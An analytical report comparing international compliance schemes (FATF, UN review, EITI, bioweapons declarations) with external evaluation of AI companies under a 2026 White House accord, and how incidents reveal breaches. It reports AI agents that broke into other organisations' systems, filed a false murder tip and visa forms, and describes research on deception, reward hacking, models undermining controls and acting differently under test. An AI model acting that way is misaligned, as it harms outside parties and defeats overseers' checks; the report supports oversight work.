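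At the session before Rwanda's, states made 2,967 recommendations and the countries under review accepted 2,353 (79%), according to UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that promotes human rights through the review. Libya received the most, with 334. The Marshall Islands had the highest acceptance rate, at 95%, followed by Liberia at 94%.

These percentages are a poor measure of human rights in the countries concerned. Suppose one state recommends that a government continue its efforts to improve girls' education, and another recommends that it release a jailed opposition leader by the end of the year. If the government accepts the first and notes the second, its acceptance rate is 50%. If five friendly states each add a recommendation to continue existing efforts, and the government accepts them all, the rate rises to 86% without any change in policy.

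Human rights groups have documented that, since the review's first cycle, governments have asked friendly states to sign up to speak, and that these states' praise and mild recommendations take time away from critics. The reviewed state can then accept most of the recommendations it receives. The record still has some value, because critics can quote an accepted recommendation back to the government four or five years later, provided it was specific enough to show whether the government acted on it.

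Almost every state attended the review until 2025. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but appeared that October. The United States missed its review in November 2025 and again on 10 November 2026. According to dpa-AFX, it was the first UN member to boycott a cycle completely without submitting a national report.

Outlook India's *Trump Administration Boycotts UN Human Rights Review, US Assessment Delayed* (2026) reports that, under the UN Human Rights Council's rules, a review cannot go ahead without the state concerned. The Council regretted the "continued non-cooperation" of the United States and moved the review to its session of 18 to 29 January 2027. The US government called the Council an "irredeemable body" and accused it of failing to condemn the worst human rights abusers.

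The Council's rules allow it to address "persistent non-cooperation" once it has exhausted efforts to persuade a state to cooperate, but they do not define the term or set a penalty. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) used the word "persistent" and urged UN members to ensure that the refusal had consequences. So far, the Council has responded only by setting a third date for the US review.

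FATF adopted its report on the United States eleven days before the second missed review, so the same government took part in one peer review while boycotting another. FATF's findings can affect how foreign banks treat a country, and FATF treats refusal to take part as a reason for closer scrutiny. The human rights review has no comparable way to penalize absence. That may explain the boycott, but the US government's hostility to the Council may explain it just as well.

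### Oil and mining revenue: matching two sets of figures

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) concerns the money that governments receive from oil, gas and mining. More than 50 countries take part. Joining is voluntary, but a country that joins accepts a common standard, last revised in 2023, and regular assessments against it.

Each country sets up a group of government, company and civil society representatives to oversee the work. Companies disclose what they paid in taxes, royalties and other fees, and government agencies disclose what they received. The figures must show the company, the type of payment and, if a payment relates to a particular project, the project. Countries publish this information every year, and it may be up to two years old.

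Comparing the figures can reveal errors or missing money. Suppose a mining company reports paying $100 million in royalties but the ministry records receiving $92 million. The difference might come from exchange rates or a payment that arrived after the end of the year. If neither explains it, citizens and auditors know which company, agency and type of payment to ask about.

Problems can remain even if the figures match. A company and a ministry can both report a payment of $100 million when an honest contract would have brought in $200 million, and both can leave out a bribe. The figures don't show whether the government spent the money well. However, the initiative also requires information on contracts, company ownership and how revenue is allocated.

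The initiative judges each country through a process called validation, usually about every three years. Its international staff review published data and documents and consult all three groups involved. Its board, which includes governments, companies and civil society organisations, makes the final decision. Civil society therefore has a say both inside the country and on the board that judges it.

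The board scores a country from 0 to 100 on stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact, then averages the three scores. The transparency score depends largely on whether the country disclosed the required information. The outcomes and impact score covers, for example, whether the data reached the public and whether the government followed up on recommendations. This score comes closer to rating results, but it measures what came of the disclosures and does not directly measure corruption.

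After each validation, the board sets corrective actions and a date for the next validation. It can suspend a country for a very low score, for serious failures in stakeholder participation or for missing a publication deadline. If the problems continue, it can remove the country. Suspension is public and can harm a government's reputation with investors and lenders, but the initiative can't force anyone to disclose a payment.

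Azerbaijan is the best documented example of a government that met the reporting requirements while undermining the people who were supposed to check its reporting. In 2009 it became the first country recognised as compliant with the initiative's rules at the time. It later restricted foreign funding for independent organisations, and the authorities froze some groups' bank accounts. A government can still publish matching figures after such restrictions, but fewer people can safely question them.

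The board downgraded Azerbaijan in 2015 because of the restrictions and suspended it on 9 March 2017 after the government failed to make the required changes. Azerbaijan left the initiative the next day. Validation had identified the problem, but the penalty put little pressure on the government once it no longer wanted to be a member. The United States also stopped implementing the standard in 2017, saying the requirements did not fully fit its legal framework.

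### Biological weapons: declarations that nobody routinely checks

The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has been in force since 1975 and has nearly 190 member states, but no inspectors. Its yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, have a weaker legal basis than the ban because the members agreed on them politically, at a review conference in 1986. The members expanded them in 1991.

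Each state is supposed to submit its forms by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year. The forms ask about:

- high-containment laboratories and national biodefence programmes
- unusual outbreaks of disease
- policy on publishing the results of biological research
- relevant laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive biological programmes
- vaccine production facilities

Governments fill in the forms themselves, and a small UN support unit in Geneva collects them and shares them with the other members. The unit has no mandate to judge whether the answers are complete or true. Each government also decides whether to make its declaration public. A state with no changes to report can tick "nothing new to declare", which saves work, but readers then cannot tell whether officials checked the old answers.

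For decades, well under half of the members submitted declarations in a typical year, though participation rose to about half in the early 2020s. A missing declaration is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since a small government may lack the staff to complete it. A state that is hiding a programme can also submit a full set of declarations on time.

The Soviet Union submitted declarations from 1987 while it was running a large, secret biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. In 1992 Russia acknowledged an offensive programme in its declaration.

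The declarations had not exposed the programme, but they gave other governments official statements to compare with what they learned from defectors and intelligence. Outsiders can make a similar comparison today by looking for laboratories that appear in scientific papers but not in a country's public forms. Such a mismatch would justify a question, though it could also result from a clerical mistake or a laboratory that the forms don't cover.

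Member states tried to negotiate a system of declarations and visits to verify compliance with the treaty. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not reliably catch violators and could expose confidential information. The yearly declarations continued without a verification system.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of illegal biological activity in Ukrainian laboratories, which both denied. Its proposal for a Council commission to investigate failed, with two members in favour, three against and ten abstaining. Neither route provides a routine check on the declarations, and a permanent member of the Council could veto an investigation into itself.

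### The four schemes compared

| | FATF | Universal Periodic Review | EITI | Biological weapons declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 205 jurisdictions | All 193 UN members are due for review, but the United States has missed two dates | More than 50 countries | About half of nearly 190 treaty members in the early 2020s |
| **Who judges** | Experts from other countries propose ratings, and the members adopt the report | Other states make recommendations, and the reviewed state chooses which to accept | The initiative's staff assess the country, and its board decides | No one has the task, though other states can read the forms |
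| **Evidence** | Laws, statistics, cases, other governments' feedback and a visit | A national report, UN information and submissions from outside groups | Payment and revenue data, documents and consultations | The government's own answers |
| **How often** | A six-year cycle, with follow-up in between | About every four and a half years | Yearly data, with validation about every three years | Yearly |
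| **What follows a bad result** | Closer follow-up, public listing and calls for stricter checks or countermeasures | More recommendations and questions at the next review | Corrective actions, suspension or removal | Nothing automatic, though states can seek consultations or complain to the Security Council |
| **How participants game it** | They pass laws and make little use of them | They recruit friendly speakers and accept mild recommendations | They publish data while restricting independent critics | They submit forms that leave out secret work |

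## External auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

Assessors from the Financial Action Task Force can request a government's records and question bank staff in private. AI companies have begun to give some outsiders similar access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host independent evaluators, and later that month six companies promised outside audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies choose the evaluators and set most of the terms, so the terms of each agreement largely determine what an evaluator can establish.

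### The four layers of the accord

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's clauses at length. Each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into technical systems.
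2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in training gains access to the open internet. Monitoring software should raise an alarm, and the internal team should check that somebody responded and blocked the access. The outside auditor should find out whether the alarm would work again. If managers would rather continue the training run, the directors can overrule them.

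National Law Review points out that the signatories set no standard for what an auditor must test, no qualifications and no rules on independence, and that they named no auditors. They did not promise to publish the findings. No federal agency supervises compliance, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The board committee has no instructions on what to do if an auditor reports a serious problem.

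One company could therefore hire a consultancy to confirm that it has a monitoring policy, while another could give experienced researchers six months of access to its training logs. Both could announce that they had passed an independent audit, and outsiders would need to see the reports to tell the audits apart.

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which would be around the start of February 2027.

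Some defenders of the accord prefer it to regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step and a path towards a self-regulation standard, but acknowledges that other questions remain unanswered. National Law Review makes a fuller case for this approach, arguing that rules on how to build a model may soon be out of date, whereas a duty to have controls and get them tested can survive changes in the technology. It adds that companies know things about their systems that regulators do not.

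This is a good argument for keeping the choice of tests flexible, but a weaker one for omitting rules on publication or conflicts of interest, which would not become obsolete when a new model came out. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### The deadlines set in December

Task force members met the companies on 3 December 2026. The White House statement on the meeting gave the first dates for the accord. CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) both quote the statement.

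| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models in critical areas |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

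An auditor hired at the end of December would have about a month before the board committee met. The company's minimum standards might not exist until the day of the meeting, so the auditor would have little to measure the controls against. The first board reviews will probably depend mostly on what the companies' own teams report.

Outsiders can check whether each company announces a roadmap by the deadline. They may be unable to check the other items, because in the quoted parts of the statement the companies do not promise to name the auditor or publish the standards. A roadmap is only a plan, and the companies have not given a common date for putting the technical controls into operation.

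Anthropic and OpenAI had both named outside evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR examine internal models and non-public evidence for a report it published in May 2026. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public version. Nvidia and xAI did not take part, though xAI has given METR access for other work. All of this came before the accord, so it does not show whether any company has met its terms.

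### What an evaluator needs

To check the promise that models do not break into technical systems, an evaluator needs access to the models, including those that only the company's staff use, because an intrusion can happen during training, months before a release. The evaluator also needs records such as logs of what models did, alerts from monitoring software, and notes from whoever dealt with those alerts.

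Staff can explain what the records leave out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The documents are valuable because staff wrote them before a reviewer asked for them. Interviews can alert an evaluator to problems it would not have thought to look for.

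Evaluators also need time, since even honest ones with good access can miss things when they can't analyse all the material themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's office. They had two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

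If evaluators cannot publish, only the company learns what they found. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. Disclosing these limits matters because a report of no intrusions is weak evidence if the evaluator could see only a tenth of the logs.

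Finally, an evaluator needs some protection from dismissal. A company that can end the arrangement at any time can do so just before an embarrassing report, and the evaluator knows this from the start. US rules on financial auditing offer a partial remedy by requiring a public company that replaces its auditor to disclose the change and any disagreements over its accounts. AI companies could promise similar disclosures when they replace an evaluator, while keeping the right to choose their evaluators.

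### Auditing a process and testing a model

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. This is a different job from monitoring "model safety", which is how the White House described the auditor's task in the December statement.

A process auditor checks whether the monitoring software ran throughout training, whether staff read its alerts, and how they responded. An evaluator testing a model might place it in a simulated network, give it a task, and watch whether it attacks machines it was supposed to leave alone.

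A company can follow all its procedures and still miss dangerous behaviour they were not designed to catch. Testing can find such behaviour, but a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated this effect. A test also covers only the version of the model tested, whereas a sound process should help with the next version too.

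Outside evaluators can also review a developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) calls this a confirmatory assessment. The evaluators examine how the developer carried out its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they use independent methods instead.

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with the dangers of automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models. METR considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to answer similar surveys accurately.

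A reviewer can reject a company's argument without rejecting its conclusion. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes a METR review as questioning a risk report's method while affirming that the risk is low. Such criticism is still useful because the company may use the same method to assess a more capable model whose risk is not low.

A stress test of a company's monitoring combines both approaches. The evaluator has an AI agent attempt something forbidden, then checks whether the software raises an alarm and whether anyone acts on it. METR has published such work on Anthropic's internal monitoring and has done a similar exercise with OpenAI. These tests are probably the most direct evidence available for the accord's third layer, since they show whether a control works as well as whether it exists.

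### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so (quoted in SE Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

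This goes further than the accord. An embedded evaluator with this role could check whether a company had followed its own safety framework before releasing a model, which outsiders who score companies from public documents cannot do.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR access to its internal systems (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what was removed.

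Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- In the third, which METR has, they get employee-like access with publication rights similar to those in the second.

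SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

These terms were negotiated. According to a Reuters report published by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic then became more open in them. Information needed to judge a risk can also be commercially valuable, so outsiders will find some redactions hard to assess even if the company acts in good faith.

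### What OpenAI has agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It linked the programme to the accord, under which it had "agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. The non-profit's staff were due to begin six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December, examining whether the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. They can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, transcripts of earlier runs and OpenAI's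 written arguments that its models are safe.

OpenAI approves each member of the Transluce team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce can take disputes to that committee and publicly report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

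Apollo Research has a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

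Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If Apollo could not access the logs and OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

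Critics argue that these arrangements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report misconduct would have good reason to stay silent.

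Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected, thezvi reports. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more cautious with the assessors.

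OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, and its terms may differ from those of the first.

As thezvi observes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although that was the first task in Amodei's description. This is the biggest gap for anyone monitoring commitments. Good reports from all four would reveal much about OpenAI's models and tests, but could leave open whether the company had kept its promises.

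| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It cannot see customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | It needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models' capabilities and behaviour | Anthropic pays it and is its business partner |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine controls | It cannot freely publish what employees tell it |
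| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

### Whether a chosen auditor will be lenient

An auditor that depends on a company for work has a reason to avoid upsetting it. If an audit firm gives a harsh verdict, the company can hire a more lenient one the next year, and other firms will notice. This pressure can affect even an honest auditor's judgement, for example about whether a missing log is a serious failure or a clerical mistake.

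Accenture's work for Anthropic shows how an embedded evaluator can have a conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consultancy as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A finding that Anthropic's controls had failed could therefore damage a business that Accenture helps run. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

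Refusing payment only partly frees an evaluator from pressure by the companies it evaluates. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure usage. Transluce takes no fee for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models needs the companies' cooperation, so losing access could hurt it as much as losing a contract.

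SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence and sufficient staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants would have to withdraw from an audit if they had certain personal relationships with the people they were auditing. Gyges also rejects the comparison with banking, where supervisors have the power of the state behind them.

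METR's record is some evidence against the charge of leniency. It publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. But the criticism was about the quality of an argument and did not require Anthropic to delay a product. It is still unknown how METR or Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened a major release.

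### Changing who selects and pays the auditor

Professional standards could address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare its terms with those of other evaluators. But an AI evaluator that ignores a voluntary standard mainly risks its reputation, whereas a professional body or regulator can discipline accountants who break their rules, which is partly why those rules are effective.

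A public register of AI auditors could add some accountability. California legislators proposed one in Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025. Auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Companies and the public could look up an auditor before relying on its work. A register would not by itself remove auditors' incentive to be lenient, because a company could still choose and pay the auditor most favourable to it.

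Under pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund and an administrator pays each auditor a set amount whatever the result, so no company controls its auditor's fee. Random assignment prevents a company from choosing a lenient auditor. The two measures work best together, because an auditor paid from the fund may still want the company to select it again, and a randomly assigned auditor may still soften its findings if the company controls its fee. A randomised trial with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors reported pollution more truthfully under a package that included both measures.

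Such a system would be harder to run for AI companies than it was for factories. Few organisations can test frontier models, and some have ties to the companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire declined. If conflicts like this ruled out several evaluators, only a handful might be left for a random draw. The companies would also want to vet anyone who could see their secrets, and a broad right to reject people on security grounds could give them back the power to choose their evaluators.

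Secrecy between competitors is a weaker objection, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The six signatories could start with a short list of evaluators they all accept, common rules on access and publication, and a fund that none of them controls. They would also need to agree on what happens if a company is assigned a strict auditor and then withdraws. Azerbaijan left the oil and mining transparency scheme the day after the scheme suspended it, and AI companies could leave a voluntary audit pool in the same way.

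## What breaches and incidents reveal

Checklists, scores and audits mostly show how well a state or company has prepared to keep a promise, whereas an incident can show what it did. If investigators prove that a government's hackers deliberately cut off the power to another country's hospitals, that government's laws and training under norm f, on critical infrastructure, are weak evidence that it follows the norm.

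Known incidents are a biased sample because someone has to detect each one, trace it and disclose it. Suppose victims detect half of all hostile operations, investigators trace a fifth of those to a culprit, and governments announce half of the traced cases. The public would then hear about 5% of the operations. That 5% would also be unrepresentative, since a blackout is much easier to notice than a theft of documents.

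Researchers also select which incidents to study. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Use of Norms to foster Trust and Security* (2021) tested cyber norms against nine well-known events, including the Stuxnet and SolarWinds operations. It chose them partly for their media coverage, demonstrable harm and successful mitigation, and concluded that today's norms would have helped mitigate many of them. That may be true of famous cases that people contained, but the exercise could not cover operations that nobody noticed.

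### How a government attributes an attack

Identifying who carried out a cyberattack usually starts with technical traces. The victim's staff or a security company collects the malicious software, the addresses of the servers it contacted and the times the attackers were active, then compares them with traces from earlier operations. A match may point to a known group, but attackers can copy another group's tools.

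Intelligence agencies can add intercepted messages, informants' reports or information from inside the attackers' network. This material may identify the unit responsible and the person who gave the order, which technical traces rarely do. It is especially useful for norms c, f and k, under which an accuser has to show what a state knew.

Ministers then make a political decision about whether to go public. An accusation could expose an informant, disrupt negotiations or create pressure to retaliate. A government can therefore keep quiet even when it is confident that it knows who attacked it.

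A state that publicly attributes an incident issues a statement, often together with allies, and may add sanctions or criminal charges. Under norm b, states should weigh all the relevant information after an incident. The UN experts of 2015 added that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts, but set no standard of proof. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* points out that most states lack the capabilities to attribute incidents, that those with them are reluctant to share what they know through formal multilateral channels, and that there is no agreed method.

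### From the Viasat attack to the accusation

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces and households across Europe used the network. In Germany, a manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept running.

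Viasat published an account of the attack on 30 March but did not name a culprit. The next day, researchers at the security company SentinelOne described software that they believed had disabled the modems. They linked it with medium confidence to a tool that US authorities had tied to Russian state hackers in 2018. On 10 May, 75 days after the attack, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and other governments publicly blamed Russia. Britain's cyber security agency said Russia was almost certainly responsible, but the governments did not publish the intelligence behind their conclusion.

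The EU did invoke the UN framework, declaring that the attack went against the expectations of responsible behaviour that all UN members, including Russia, had set. But it did not name norm f or any other norm. An accusation under norm f would have been harder to defend, because the norm covers only damage that breaches international law, and in wartime a network used by an army may be a lawful target. The general wording avoided that argument but left it unclear which promise Russia had broken.

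Other accusations have taken much longer. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the eleven norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but US prosecutors did not charge Russian military intelligence officers over the attack until October 2020. Anyone assessing in 2017 whether Russia had followed norm f would not have had the detailed evidence in those charges.

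### What researchers can establish without governments

Security companies and university groups can often show that an intrusion happened, which tools the attackers used and who else they targeted. In 2009 researchers in Canada, including some at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, traced a spying network they called GhostNet. They found 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries, many in ministries, embassies and other sensitive places. Much of the network's infrastructure was in China, but the researchers declined to conclude that the Chinese government ran it.

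Their caution reflects a common limit of outside research. Researchers can link an operation to a group or a location, but they rarely learn who ordered it without an informant or a leak. They also see only some of the victims. A security company knows most about its paying customers' networks, while charities and small governments may have nobody monitoring theirs. The Internet Governance Forum found that its case studies were deeper when contributors interviewed people close to the event, because published reports often left out those most affected.

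Governments direct official accusations mainly at their rivals, and private research can correct this bias. Security companies thoroughly analysed Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and journalists later reported that the United States and Israel were behind it. Neither government has officially acknowledged this, so a count of official accusations would miss one of the best-known attacks on infrastructure.

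Some breaches of norm c may need little technical attribution. CircleID describes fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020. The locations are public, so the dispute is about what each government knew and whether it did enough. Myanmar's army raided one large compound, KK Park, in October 2025. A monitor would have to judge whether such raids are the reasonable steps the UN experts meant in 2021 or a show for foreign governments.

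### AI companies' models in other people's systems

An AI developer can often attribute an incident more easily than a government can, because it has records of what its models did. The affected organisation may see only unexplained access to its systems. In 2026, how soon anyone learned of an incident therefore depended largely on whether developers searched their records and how quickly they told those affected.

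Hugging Face was the first to notice the July attack against it. It announced the attack on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its later technical report.

Anthropic found most of its cases itself, through a review of transcripts that began in July. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its 9 October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), described less serious cases, some involving government websites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

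Two of the affected agencies then gave their own accounts. Philadelphia's police department announced that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder and that a spam filter had stopped the tip before it reached investigators. The State Department confirmed that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website, none of which the department had processed.

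| Affected party and developer | Event in 2026 | Developer aware | Affected party told | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| US State Department (Anthropic) | One form in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | More than four months for the first form |
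| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | It detected the attack itself | None |

The Philadelphia dates come from the police, via Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Reports conflict on the dates of the visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 August forms to 2025, which would make the delay more than a year. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to between May and August 2026.

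Google may have had a similar delay. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a security company, says Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

Each total combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then took to tell those affected. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip and another nine to inform the police. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August, so it waited between 10 and 40 days before telling the Australian government. Slow discovery may reflect weak monitoring. Once a company knows, it controls most of the remaining delay, though it may need some of that time to establish what happened and find the right person to contact.

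Long delays can also destroy evidence. TechRadar notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian officials would have had six days to save the records from 18 June.

It is less clear whether these delays broke a promise. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic. The company had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its ASL-2 safety standard, but that promise concerned a model's capabilities, not its actions. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip the day before it signed the White House Accord. The Accord's four layers of controls include no deadline for telling affected parties.

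### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can reveal incidents that their employer detected and kept secret, and may show what managers knew. The Internet Governance Forum included Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures among its nine events. Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents on American surveillance programmes. Similar documents today could be direct evidence about norm e, which covers privacy.

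Public warnings from AI company staff are often less specific. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September said people building AI believe it "could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. This testimony is useful evidence of what insiders believe, but it does not by itself identify a broken commitment. To identify one, a monitor would need something like a dated test result and a record of the decision that followed.

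Evidence from insiders is rare because disclosing it can end a career. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, protects frontier developers' safety staff when they report certain severe risks. Whistleblowers see only part of an organisation and choose which documents to release, so their claims need checking against other records.

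### What the US government has asked for since

The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's report the day it came out by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It said the process was "not optional". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reports by Anadolu Agency and Axios, notes that nothing specified how officials would monitor compliance or what sanctions they could impose.

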